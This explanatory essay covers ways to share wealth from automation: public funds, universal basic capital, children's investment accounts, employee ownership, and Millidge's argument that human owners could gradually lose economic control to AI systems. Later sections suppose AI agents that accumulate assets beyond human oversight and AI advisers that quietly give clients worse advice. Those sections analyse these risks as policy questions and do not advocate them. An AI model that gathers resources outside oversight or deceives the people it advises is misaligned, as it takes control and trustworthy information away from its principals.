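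Norway's fund fell by 23% in 2008 and gained about 26% the following year. The government did not have to sell shares while prices were low, because it still had tax and oil income. A state that relied on its fund to replace most people's wages would be far less able to wait for a recovery.

The fund also votes its shares, but cautiously. The central bank manages it under the finance ministry's rules. It may not own more than 10% of a company's voting shares or buy Norwegian companies. Its managers publish their votes five days before each shareholder meeting and usually support the company's board. In November 2025 they voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but Tesla's other shareholders approved it by a wide margin. A 1% stake lets the Norwegian public take part in the debate but gives it very little control over the company.

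Politicians have more influence through the fund's ethical rules, which have led it to sell its shares in tobacco companies, among others. But a public that lives partly on a company's profits has a reason to overlook what the company does. In the same month as the Tesla vote, Norway's parliament suspended sales under the rules while it reviewed them. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

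Most countries could not match this fund's size per person. For Americans to own as much per person as Norwegians do, the United States would need a fund of about $120 trillion, well above the value of all its listed companies. Norway could build up so much per person because it has only 5.6 million people and sold its oil abroad.

### Why Sweden's wage-earner funds ended

Sweden tried for less than a decade to move company ownership towards workers. In the 1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the country's main trade union federation, proposed that larger companies should issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to funds run by the unions. If a company's yearly profit was 10% of its value, the funds would gain shares worth 2% of the company each year and would own half of it after about 35 years, compared with 90 days under Sanders's levy.

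Business owners saw the plan as a slow takeover of the economy, and even the governing Social Democrats came to doubt it. At least 75,000 people marched against the plan in Stockholm in October 1983. During the debate, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a verse in which he called the funds crap. Parliament passed a much weaker law that December. It created five regional funds, which bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. No fund could own 8% or more of a company's votes.

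The Swedish funds never gained control of major companies. In 1991 voters elected a centre-right government led by Carl Bildt, which abolished them and gave much of the money to research foundations. The funds had never sent cheques to ordinary Swedes, so few people lost anything they would notice. Alaska's dividend has been cut many times, but no governor has managed to abolish it. A yearly payment gives residents a reason to defend a fund, but also a reason to want the money spent now.

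Swedish companies also operated under limits on how much money could leave the country, the last of which Sweden lifted in 1989. An AI company today can find investors, customers and data centres in many countries.

### A state that regulates the companies it owns

Critics on the right and some on the left worry that a government cannot regulate a company whose profits it needs. DeHaven compares such a government to a referee who owns a stake in the teams. The government also buys from AI companies and decides who may export their technology. Suppose that, just before an election, regulators find a popular AI system dangerous and consider banning it for six months. If the fund owns half the developer, the ban would reduce payments to every household. Oil states have the same conflict of interest, and few are eager to restrict drilling.

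Norway avoids much of this by buying only foreign companies, which its own ministries rarely regulate, but this also gives up the control Sanders wants. A non-voting stake in domestic companies removes some of the pressure on boards, but the state still gains from higher profits. The best compromise may be to have separate bodies hold the shares and enforce the safety rules, each with its own appointments and budget, though a president who could dismiss the members of both would still control them.

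The American Action Forum adds that one owner with directors in every AI company could weaken competition. It overstates the case when it says that such common ownership is generally illegal. American law bars one person from sitting on the boards of competing companies, but large investment managers legally own shares in almost all of them. The concern about competition is still reasonable, and the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how companies compete. That ban could also stop the commission from asking rival companies to slow down together, one of Sanders's stated aims, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others.

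Companies might also leave. The bill would still tax a firm that moved its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same, but it could not tax a company that started in Canada or Singapore. Founders choosing where to set up would compare keeping all of their company with keeping half. The United States can probably demand more than most countries because it has the investors, chips and engineers, but a small country that imposed a 50% levy alone might end up with shares worth very little.

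Political capture of a public fund can be worse than bad regulation. In Malaysia, officials and their associates stole about $4.5 billion from the state investment company 1MDB between 2009 and 2015, according to American prosecutors. Courts later convicted the former prime minister, Najib Razak, over money that had reached his accounts. Published accounts, outside auditors and voting records like Norway's make theft harder to hide. They are less useful against a government that openly favours friendly companies, which many countries allow as industrial strategy.

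Later politicians could also sell off a public fund. Sanders's ban on selling shares would be an ordinary law, so another Congress could repeal it, sell the shares and use the money for tax cuts. Britain's government sold most of its large state companies in the 1980s, including British Telecom and British Gas. It marketed the shares to small investors as a way to own part of the economy, and many of these investors soon sold.

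## Shares held by individuals and workers

Britain's share sales of the 1980s drew on an older hope that a country where most people own property would have less inequality to correct afterwards. The economist James Meade made this case in 1964, partly with automation in mind. He worried that output per worker could become very high while nearly all of it went to a few property owners, and he wanted the state to spread ownership, for example by taxing large inheritances. The philosopher John Rawls borrowed Meade's term for such a society, "property-owning democracy", and preferred it to a welfare state, which lets a few people own most of the wealth and then pays everyone else a minimum income.

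This approach is now called predistribution. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, describe it as giving people skills and income-earning assets early, so that the state has less to tax and pay out later. For example, firms in a village of 100 households might earn £5 million a year, paying £3 million in wages and keeping £2 million as profit. Each household earns £30,000 in wages. Automation then cuts wages to £5,000 a household and raises profits to £4.5 million. If five households own the firms, the other 95 each need £25,000 to recover their lost wages, so the council has to take almost £2.4 million a year from the five, more than half of their profits. If all 100 households own equal shares, each receives £45,000 in profit and the council doesn't have to take anything.

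Giving people shares early, known as predistribution, is still a form of redistribution because someone has to give up or pay for the shares. Huang and Manning think acting early matters because owners may be too powerful to tax by the time most people need support. Their main American example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning soldiers access to education, home loans and business loans. It helped create a large middle class, although many black veterans gained little because banks and colleges turned them away.

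Ownership that starts out equal also tends to become unequal. If two people each start with $100,000 earning 5% a year, and one spends the earnings while the other reinvests them, after 30 years one still has $100,000 and the other has $432,000. This is one reason Meade and Rawls both wanted to tax inheritance in addition to spreading ownership.

### How much capital each person would need

Universal basic capital (UBC) would have to spread ownership that is now concentrated. The richest 10% of American households hold about 90% of shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half hold about 1%, according to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*.

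To receive $1,000 a month from assets that pay out 4% a year, a person needs $300,000. Giving that to every American at once would cost $102 trillion, more than all listed American companies are worth. Starting with newborns would be far cheaper. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, about $125,000 invested at birth grows to $300,000 by age 18. With roughly 3.6 million births a year, that would cost about $450 billion annually, or 1.4% of GDP, compared with 13.2% for a universal basic income of the same size. But nobody would receive income from the scheme for 18 years, and it would take most of a century to cover the whole population.

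A government could instead pay a UBI and let those who want shares buy them. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why it might hand out shares itself. People who have always lived on wages may save too little or rely too much on future payments. Concentrated ownership could also give a few owners of automated firms too much political power, which could harm even people with no interest in investing. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

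A UBC scheme could hand out shares without votes, or let small shareholders together veto certain changes to company policy. Millions of people with a few votes each would find it hard to act together unless they could assign their votes to someone they trusted. It is also unclear how much control such votes would give them over a firm run by AI systems.

### The American children's accounts

In July 2025, the United States created a small version of universal basic capital (UBC) with a law that set up "Trump accounts", investment accounts for children. The government offers a one-time $1,000 deposit to American citizens born from 2025 to 2028 who have a Social Security number, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. Eastern Eye's *Trump Accounts* notes that parents have to request the deposit, even if the government has already opened the account.

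Until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, a Trump Account can hold only low-cost funds that track a broad index of mainly American companies, such as the S&P 500. The IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026) sets out these limits, which include a ban on single-industry funds and a 0.1% cap on yearly fees. An index fund would therefore own part of both a shoe company that replaced its workers with robots and the listed company that made the robots. The fund's managers usually vote the shares, so the child has no direct say in either company.

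Families can hardly ever take money out before the year the child turns 18. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Analysis of Notice 2025-68* (2025) lists four exceptions, including moving the money to another such account and the death of the child. From that year on, the account mostly follows the rules for ordinary American retirement accounts. Withdrawals are generally taxable, with a 10% penalty before age 59½ unless the money is spent on things like college or a first home.

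Friends, relatives and employers can add up to $5,000 a year between them. The value of the first deposit at 18 is

value = $1,000 × (1 + r)^18

where r is the yearly return after inflation and fees. The table also shows what happens if a family adds $5,000 at the end of each of the 18 years. All figures are in today's prices.

| Yearly return (r) | $1,000 deposit alone | Deposit plus $5,000 a year |
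|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,700 | $118,800 |
| 5% | $2,400 | $143,100 |
| 7% | $3,400 | $173,400 |

At a 5% return, a child could draw $8 a month at 18 without reducing the capital if the account held only the government's deposit, or about $477 if the family had paid in the maximum. California Insider quotes a White House projection that a fully funded account could reach $1.9 million by age 28. That would take a return of around 15% a year, about 1.5 times what American shares have earned over the long run before inflation.

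*SpaceX to give one share to every active Trump Account*, published by More, reports that the government had created nearly 70 million Trump Accounts by October 2026, over 60 million of them automatically, and had put in $1.3 billion. Total deposits had passed $9 billion by late November, including just over $1 billion from families and friends, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account*. The money from families and friends averages about $14 per account. Most of it will probably go to children whose parents can afford to save, which is the critics' main complaint.

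Connecticut invests $3,200 for each baby whose birth is covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and nothing for babies from richer families. Recipients can claim the money between the ages of 18 and 30 for purposes such as training or a home.

Britain has already tried a scheme for all children, the Child Trust Fund. It gave most babies born from September 2002 a £250 voucher for an account locked until they turned 18. A new government ended the scheme for children born after 2 January 2011, cancelling future gifts as easily as any other spending, but children who already had accounts kept them. Hundreds of thousands of young adults have yet to claim their accounts, often because they don't know they exist.

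The American deposits also go only to children, and those born after 2028 won't get them unless Congress renews the program. If machines took over most work within five years, the oldest children with the $1,000 deposit would be six.

### Gifts of shares from companies and their owners

Rich donors have added to the children's accounts. The computer maker Michael Dell and his wife promised $250 each to 25 million children, according to CBS News' *Michael Dell to donate $250 each to 25 million U.S. children*. On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk said he would give "one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America" the next year, calling it "the first of many", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026). SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, first sold shares to the public in June. The day before Musk's pledge, Anthropic had announced its Public Benefit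 Fund, and Musk had replied that it should give the shares directly to the public.

In November Musk doubled the promise to two SpaceX shares per American child, one from SpaceX and one from him. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) values this at about $18.35 billion for 72 million children, or roughly $255 each. The share price had fallen by about 13% since the first promise.

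SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December, and Musk's should follow after June 2027, when he is free to transfer them. The company says its gift is for "currently active" accounts but has not defined the term, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares*. A child generally could not sell donated shares for five years or until the end of the year they turned 17, whichever came first. Nobody has fully explained how a single company's shares fit with the rule that the accounts hold only index funds.

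The gift would give children very little say in SpaceX. Musk owns billions of shares, and Forbes puts his stake at 38%, so there must be more than 5 billion shares. The children's 144 million would be less than 3% of them. Musk also decides when the shares arrive and whether to give more. A legal right to shares would not depend on Musk's generosity or on how SpaceX is doing.

### Universal basic capital in California

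California may extend the idea to adults. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to study ways of helping workers displaced by AI. One option is UBC, which here could also mean a stake in a public wealth fund, according to SFist's *Newsom Orders Safeguards For Workers From AI-Related Job Displacement* (2026). Newsom also told officials to review whether displaced workers could receive shares as part of severance pay and how to support employee-owned companies.

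California Governor Newsom's executive order on AI and the workforce does not create any accounts or payments. According to Akin's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026), it does not have the force of law. The order gave officials 180 days, until mid-November, to make recommendations on severance. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what happens to the recommendations.

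Poorer countries could try a smaller version. *Safety net cue*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper Mint, calculates that paying ₹1,000 a month (around $11) to all adults below the income-tax threshold would cost over ₹11 trillion a year. It suggests giving citizens small portfolios of shares in state-owned companies and state-backed start-ups, with some deterrent to selling them. This would cost the government much less now, but the portfolios would not include shares in the foreign AI companies that might be taking work from Indian call centres.

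### What Russians did with their vouchers

Russia is an example of a government giving shares to a poor population and letting people sell at once. From October 1992 every citizen, including children, could pay a small fee to collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could use it to bid for shares in state companies, put it in an investment fund or sell it for cash. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

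Prices in Russia had risen about 26-fold during 1992, wiping out many families' savings. Many people sold their vouchers, often on the street, for $4 to $20. Others handed them to investment funds, some of which disappeared with the money. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who worked on the programme, calculated that prices at the voucher auctions implied a total value of under $12 billion for all of Russian industry, or about $80 per citizen, in a country with some of the world's largest reserves of oil and gas.

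Workers could also buy a majority of the shares in their own company on favourable terms, and most companies chose this option. By 1994 managers and workers together owned about two thirds of the average privatised firm. Workers seldom used their votes against the managers, who controlled their jobs and often bought their shares. Ownership became more concentrated over the following years.

Voucher sales were not the only cause, since some of Russia's largest fortunes came from deals in 1995, when the government sold big stakes in oil and metal companies to a few bankers very cheaply. Many of the companies people could have bought with their vouchers later failed, so a pensioner who sold hers for food may have made a sensible choice. But the timing of the voucher sales is a serious warning for UBC. If automation cut wages quickly, millions of households would need cash in the same months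 and would be selling to people who had plenty of it.

People also sold their shares in calmer conditions. Individuals owned 28% of listed British shares in 1981, before most of the privatisations, and about 11% in 2022. *Owning the Future*, from the Institute for Public Policy Research, concludes that the "shareholder democracy" of the 1980s left ownership more concentrated.

A government could ban people from selling their UBC shares, but they could still borrow against them and lose the dividends to a lender. American law already stops people from pledging their future Social Security benefits, and a similar rule could cover UBC. Under a strict ban on both selling and borrowing, however, a mother with a sick child could not use her shares to pay for treatment.

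In the 1990s, the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult an equal number of special coupons for buying company shares. People could swap one company's shares for another's, but never for money, and the shares would return to the state when their owners died. These rules would stop rich people from buying out poor people and stop anyone from inheriting a large holding. People could still choose bad investments, and the state would have to prevent secret sales.

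### Ownership through a job

Other schemes give workers shares in the company that employs them. The main American form is the employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, which covers about 15 million people. Suppose the owner of a $10 million printing firm with 100 staff wants to retire. A trust borrows the money to buy her shares, and the firm repays the loan from its profits over ten years. Each year the trust credits a tenth of the shares to the staff, usually in proportion to their pay. At the end they hold an average of $100,000 in shares each, which the firm buys back when they leave or retire. In private companies the staff usually vote only on major events such as a sale, and a trustee votes on everything else.

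Staff pay little or nothing for their shares, but their jobs and savings then depend on the same company. United Airlines employees owned 55% of the airline from 1994, largely in return for pay cuts. It went bankrupt in 2002, and their shares became almost worthless as thousands of them were losing their jobs.

Britain's employee ownership trusts hold most of a company's shares on behalf of all its staff, who may receive part of the profits each year but don't own shares individually. Staff can't sell their interest in the trust, and they lose it when they leave. Britain had about 2,500 majority employee-owned companies in 2025. IPPR argued that better tax incentives and other measures could raise that number to over 21,000 by 2030.

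In a worker co-operative, each member has one vote, however much money they have put in. The best-known example is Mondragon, a group of co-operatives in Spain's Basque Country that began in 1956 and employs about 70,000 people. New members pay in about €15,000, which many borrow or pay in instalments. Each year the co-operative credits part of its profit to members' accounts, and they can withdraw the money when they retire. Members elect the board. The highest-paid managers generally earn no more than about six times the lowest wage.

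Mondragon's members have unusually secure jobs because one co-operative can take on workers from another. When its appliance maker, Fagor, failed in 2013 with about 5,600 employees, the group found new jobs or early retirement for most of the Basque members. Most staff at Fagor's factories in France and Poland were not members and had no right to that help.

### Effects on firms and workers

Companies with employee ownership seem to perform slightly better. A 2016 meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle, Pankaj Patel and Erik Gonzalez-Mulé combined 102 samples covering nearly 57,000 firms and found an average correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so ownership accounted for less than 0.2% of the differences in performance between firms. The correlation doesn't show that ownership improves performance, since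 successful firms may be more willing to share ownership.

Some individual studies found larger effects. Douglas Kruse and Joseph Blasi compared about 340 private American companies that adopted ESOPs with similar companies that did not. After adoption, sales and employment grew over two percentage points a year faster than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet found that small plans, those with less than 5% of the shares, benefited both workers and other shareholders in medium-sized firms. The gains were weaker in firms with many employees. If a worker who owns a thousandth of her company earns it an extra $1,000, she receives only $1, so she has little financial reason to work harder.

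The evidence on pay is mixed. A study of Washington State in the 1990s found that companies with employee stock ownership plans paid hourly wages 5% to 12% higher than similar companies and provided much larger retirement savings. In Italy, John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi estimated that worker co-operatives paid about 14% less than conventional firms. The co-operatives' wages also varied more, while their employment was steadier. Members appear to accept lower pay in bad years to keep their colleagues in work.

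The most consistent finding about employee ownership is that it makes jobs more secure. Fidan Ana Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse followed listed American companies through the recessions of 2001 and 2008. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, firms without employee ownership cut their workforce by 3.0% and those with it cut theirs by 1.7%. In Uruguay, Gabriel Burdín found that worker-managed firms were 29% less likely to close at any given time than conventional ones. Owners who choose these arrangements may already care more about their staff, which would make the effect of ownership look larger than it is.

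All these companies still needed their workers, so the studies provide little evidence about what would happen if machines could do nearly every job at a company.

### When a firm employs very few people

A co-operative might handle automation better than an ordinary company. A co-operative of 1,000 shoemakers, for example, could buy machines to do almost all the work. If the members agree to keep everyone on, with much shorter hours, they can all share the extra profit. But if 950 leave, they take only the money in their accounts, and the remaining 50 get all the future profit.

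The bigger problem is a new rival that starts with 50 workers. It has no shoemakers to keep on and no reason to share its profits with any. If it undercuts the co-operative, the 1,000 members own a failing firm. Giving shares to employees reaches fewer people as firms need fewer employees, so it protects people least in the most automated industries. It also does not reach children, carers or people already out of work.

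Some proposals would give shares to workers replaced by machines. Huang and Manning suggest that displaced truck drivers could own part of the driverless trucking companies that take over their routes. A company might give them shares in exchange for permission to operate its vehicles or for help paying for the change.

Workers would need very large shareholdings to replace a wage with dividends. Suppose a company replaces 500 call-centre workers who earn $40,000 each with software that costs $5 million a year. It saves $15 million a year. If it gave each worker $15,000 in shares, using half of the first year's saving, a 4% dividend would pay each of them $600 a year. To receive $40,000 a year in dividends, each worker would need $1 million in shares. Even if the workers received the whole saving every year, they would get only $30,000 each.

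The Predistribution Initiative, an American non-profit, has proposed a plan for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, described in ImpactAlpha. As a condition of their operating permits, driverless-taxi companies would pay 15% of their fares into a trust governed by the drivers. The trust would pay the drivers some income now, buy them a limited stake in the taxi companies and put the rest into a mix of other investments. It would include drivers who never had a formal employment contract.

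In a city where 10,000 drivers each earned $30,000 a year and driverless taxis collected $500 million in fares, the trust would receive $75 million. Paying out all of it would give each driver $7,500, a quarter of their old income, and leave nothing to invest in shares. The companies would probably recover some of the money by raising fares.

A city can enforce this charge because taxis have to drive on its streets, and ImpactAlpha suggests that several large cities adopt the plan together. Manila has no similar way to enforce a charge on an American company whose software answers calls for American customers. The plan also needs a list of drivers who lost their work, so someone who would have started driving next year would receive nothing.

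## How owners could lose control of an automated economy

A driver who owns a stake in driverless taxis is more secure than one who owns nothing, as long as owners keep their share of the economy as it grows and can still steer it. In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that they probably would not. He imagined a peaceful transition in which people own everything at the start, nobody seizes their property, and AI systems gradually take over the work. Even then, he expected people's share of the economy to shrink until they had little power over it.

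### Why owning everything might not be enough

Millidge's first reason is that the most valuable kinds of capital change. Before the Industrial Revolution, most wealth was farmland. Factories, mines and railways then earned much higher returns, and people who started with little money overtook the landowners. In an automated economy, the best assets might be computing capacity, AI systems or something nobody has invented yet. People who own houses and shares in today's companies would have to move their money before it was clear what to buy.

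Millidge thinks no investor can really buy a little of everything to avoid guessing which firms will succeed. An index fund holds companies that have already sold shares to the public, but much of the growth in a technological upheaval comes from new firms. Some of these never need outside investors, because a founder who buys one factory with a small loan can buy the next with its profits. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* still recommends index funds over bets on AI companies, because IBM didn't get rich from the rise of computing, nor Yahoo from the rise of the internet. An index fund may be an ordinary saver's best choice even though it can miss the fastest-growing firms.

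Owners also lose value to the people or machines that use their capital. Suppose a landowner lets a field to a farmer who grows crops worth £100 and needs £60 for seed and living costs. Any other farmer would earn about the same, so the landowner can charge the remaining £40 as rent. A mill owner could earn £500 a year from the same site before paying rent, but the landowner knows little about mills, and his neighbours would accept £50. The mill owner therefore pays £50 and keeps £450 towards the next mill. An AI agent that rented computing capacity at the market price could likewise keep whatever it earned above that price. To stop this, people would have to control something every agent needed, act as a single seller and charge each agent exactly what the capacity was worth to it.

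Fast growth makes the leak matter more, because newcomers can reinvest what they gain.

Millidge's last reason is that managers know far more about a company than its owners do. Someone with a small stake in 500 companies has little incentive to study any of them, so shareholders mostly prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers would work faster than their shareholders, in industries the shareholders barely understood. People could remain the legal owners long after they stopped making any real decisions.

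### What happened to the landed aristocracy

At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners had most of the capital and firm control of politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment. Within a century or two, landowners were a minor force. Some lost their position in revolutions, but Millidge points out that they also declined in countries where the change was peaceful.

English history partly supports him. Cheap North American grain arrived in bulk from the late 1870s, and farm rents fell. Landowners did much better if their estates had coal or a city was expanding onto them. The Grosvenor family owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia in London, and it is still one of the richest families in Britain.

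Politics also caused much of the aristocracy's decline. Revolutionaries took land by force in France and Russia, and several governments broke up large estates. Britain introduced an estate duty in 1894 and had raised its top rate to 40% by 1919. It is therefore hard to tell how far the aristocracy would have declined through trade and investment alone.

Many aristocratic families kept a good deal of money after losing power, and their descendants have medicine and travel that no medieval lord could buy. Millidge similarly thinks that people in general would probably live better during the transition, which could last decades or centuries, and that their political power would outlast their economic power. The comparison with aristocrats therefore supports fears of relative disempowerment, in which people lose power while living better, much more than fears of absolute disempowerment.

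### How a share shrinks

Suppose the world's capital grows by a fraction g each year. Existing owners would keep their share if their own capital also grew by g. If they capture only a fraction c of that growth and newcomers get the rest, the share they still hold after n years is

share = ((1 + c × g) / (1 + g))^n

If c = 0.9 and total capital grows by 3% a year, the owners' capital grows by 2.7% a year, and after 50 years they hold 86% of the total. If total capital doubles every year, their capital grows by 90% a year, and after 50 years they hold 8%. The table shows the owners' share after 50 years, including at the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario.

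| Part of growth that owners capture | 3% growth | 18% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 93% | 78% |
| 90% | 86% | 46% | 8% |
| 50% | 48% | 2% | under 0.001% |

Millidge says that a leak of even 1% would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. That is true, but it could take a very long time, since they would still hold 78% after the economy had doubled 50 times. His argument is much stronger if, as he suspects, existing owners today capture less than half of new value. He offers no measurement of this, and nobody knows what the figure would be in an automated economy.

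Fast growth is dangerous mostly because more growth happens in the same number of years. At 3% a year, the economy is 4.4 times as large after 50 years. If it doubles every year, it reaches that size in just over two years, and the owners still hold about 90% of it. But voters and courts then have about two years, instead of 50, to notice the owners' loss and respond.

Owners can become much richer even as their share of capital shrinks. If capital doubles every year for ten years and 10% of each year's new capital leaks out of the owners' control, their share falls to 60%, but their capital grows to more than 600 times its original size.

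Owners can also lose ground without any leak, by spending. A public fund that earns 18% a year and pays out 5% grows by 13%. If everyone else earned the same return and reinvested all of it, the fund's share of all capital would fall to 11% of its original level in 50 years, even though its yearly payout would be 450 times larger. People who live on their assets cannot reinvest all their income, but a firm with no staff and no dividends could.

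### Whether AI systems could own anything

The same formula applies when a student starts a company and takes business from old firms. Existing shareholders lose part of their share to another person, which many people would welcome. When industrialists displaced landowners, the share also passed from some people to others. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if AI systems gathered assets and decided how to use them.

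American law does not let AI systems own property, and some states want to keep it that way. Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills against legal personhood for AI since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). These laws have little immediate effect, since they mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons later. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett, would also bar AI systems from owning property or financial accounts and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. An AI system's assets would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Those could be three different companies, so the bill might lead to long lawsuits over who owns the assets.

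A ban like this would block the most direct route to dilution, but it would not address much of Millidge's last point. A human director could approve every proposal from an AI system without reading it, and the company would still comply with the Ohio bill even though the AI system made the decisions.

An AI Frontiers article accepts that AI systems could use property rights to gather wealth at people's expense, but opposes broad bans on AI systems owning property. Fines might deter an AI system from breaking the law if it has assets to lose. The article suggests narrower rules, such as barring AI systems from bank accounts or the stock market. It also concedes that a powerful enough system might accumulate wealth even without legal status.

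That concession limits how much any ownership law can do. An AI system that could ignore the courts would not need to win market share, and owners would stay in charge of one that always obeyed them. Millidge's argument therefore matters most for systems between these extremes, which have aims of their own but still depend on contracts and bank accounts.

He proposes that nobody build AI agents that copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human oversight, though people could still use agents for limited jobs. He thinks firms have little to gain from that much independence. This may be too hopeful, because an agent that can run a project for five years is worth more than one that needs new instructions every hour, and firms could make agents fully independent through many small, profitable steps.

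### Companies that people own and AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that AI systems handle property through a company that people own, called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. The company can hold assets, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. AI systems run it, and a public register names its human owners. An action counts as the company's only if it carries the company's digital certificate. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can issue narrower permissions to other systems, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. A supplier can check these permissions against the register in a fraction of a second.

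The main purpose of placing AI agents inside companies is accountability. If an agent causes harm, investigators can trace the act to a company and its owners, and a court can take the company's money. The AI systems in the company would need that money to pay for computing, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to avoid breaking the law.

Owners could take all the profits and close the company whenever they liked. But Arbel and colleagues note that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to offer its AI systems a kind of salary, by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. If the systems received and reinvested a tenth of the growth, people would capture 90%, as in the middle row of the table, while still holding every share. Owners would have a reason to offer this only if AI systems had goals of their own and worked better when they could pursue them.

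Arbel and colleagues respond to the charge that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that the profits from automation will go to someone even without A-corps, quite possibly to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could bar them from critical industries, or let them grow only after they have a record of trustworthy behaviour. These safeguards are sensible as long as governments answer to voters.

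Argentina may be the first country to write AI-run companies into law. President Javier Milei announced a bill for "non-human corporations" in June 2026, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. The original text covered companies that need no employees for their ordinary operations, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*. Such a company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable for any damage with its own assets. If it had $10,000 in the bank and its software caused $1 million of damage, the victims might get only $10,000.

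Reports differ on how much human involvement the bill originally required. CNA wrote in July that a human administrator would have to oversee each company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* cites university researchers who found that the text allowed AI agents to sit on boards in place of people.

In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, agreed to require a responsible person, according to La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado*. That person could be a human or a legal entity, which might be another company, but El Cronista reports that the new wording will require identifiable humans. The Senate was still debating the bill when iProfesional described it. Under any of these versions, the company, not the AI system, would own the assets.

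Milei's government hopes the law will attract investment, though a spokesperson told CNA that nobody had yet made a commitment connected to it. If such companies settle in Argentina, they could sell online to customers in Idaho or Ohio, whose lawmakers have no say in who runs a company abroad.

### Whether AI advisers would protect owners

Owners could also have their own AI advisers. A loyal adviser as capable as the AI managers could read a company's accounts every night, spot promising new firms and vote its client's shares. Owners would then know as much as managers and lose less value to them. They would be like landowners who held half the country's wealth and also had half its engineers and industrialists working only for them.

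*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* suggests that good advisers would freeze the distribution of wealth. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, everyone would have about equally good advice and earn the same return, so everyone's share would stay the same. Human owners would not lose out to AI systems, but people who started with nothing would never catch up. On this view, a government that wanted to spread ownership would have to do it before the shares froze.

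Astral Codex Ten doubts that the shares would stay completely fixed. Voters might tax large fortunes more heavily once growth no longer depended on entrepreneurs, and large families might divide them. Differences in saving would also change the shares. If everyone received $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invested half the money would have $25 million, while a neighbour who spent it all would have none. Powerful AI might also disrupt property rights so much that shares no longer meant anything.

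The harder question is whom the advisers would obey. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI companies and governments each have an interest in making AI systems obey them. An adviser whose developer also owned a competing firm might give its client slightly worse advice for years without anyone noticing. Wealthier owners could also have better advisers. If thorough monitoring cost $100 a year, it would make sense for someone with $1 million in shares but not for a teenager with $2,400 in a children's account. Small investors would have to pool their money and then depend on whoever ran the pool.

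### Ranking the arrangements by control

In Trammell and Ho's ranking, philanthropy gives people the least control over capital, and shares combined with devices for switching machines off give them the most. The table also shows what people would depend on in each case.

| Arrangement | What people can do about the machines | What people depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The goodwill of wealthy owners |
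| Universal basic income | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms | A state that keeps paying |
| Public wealth fund | Also influence firms through the state's shares | Officials who use those shares in the public interest |
| Universal basic capital | Vote their own shares | Company law and honest managers |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Also direct or stop some of the machines | Devices that work and a state that allows their use |

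Trammell and Ho add that a fund under democratic control that used its votes forcefully might give citizens more influence than millions of people with a few shares each. Millidge's point about managers supports this, since managers can most easily ignore scattered shareholders.

They also compare the choice between cash and shares to the old argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. Some people would use the cash to buy a family farm they could control directly, but those who bought no assets would be no better protected than before.

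If dilution is the main worry, the ranking changes and a basic income protects people better than shares do. Someone who owns shares in today's companies gains nothing when an unlisted newcomer takes business from those companies, but a government can tax the newcomer too. A basic income fixed as a share of GDP would therefore keep pace with the economy however quickly new firms appeared, provided the government could collect the tax.

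### Machines that citizens could switch off

In the last row of the table, the state would give each citizen some valuable equipment or buildings, along with a device to direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. This power would replace workers' power to strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish, and use it to illustrate direct control of capital at its most extreme.

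The effect of giving residents off switches would depend heavily on how the switches were designed. Suppose 100,000 residents each controlled an equal slice of a data centre. If 20,000 of them switched off their slices, the centre would lose a fifth of its capacity, much as a factory does when a fifth of its staff walk out, but no individual could do much harm alone. If each person's switch stopped the whole building, any one of them could threaten to shut it down to get what they wanted.

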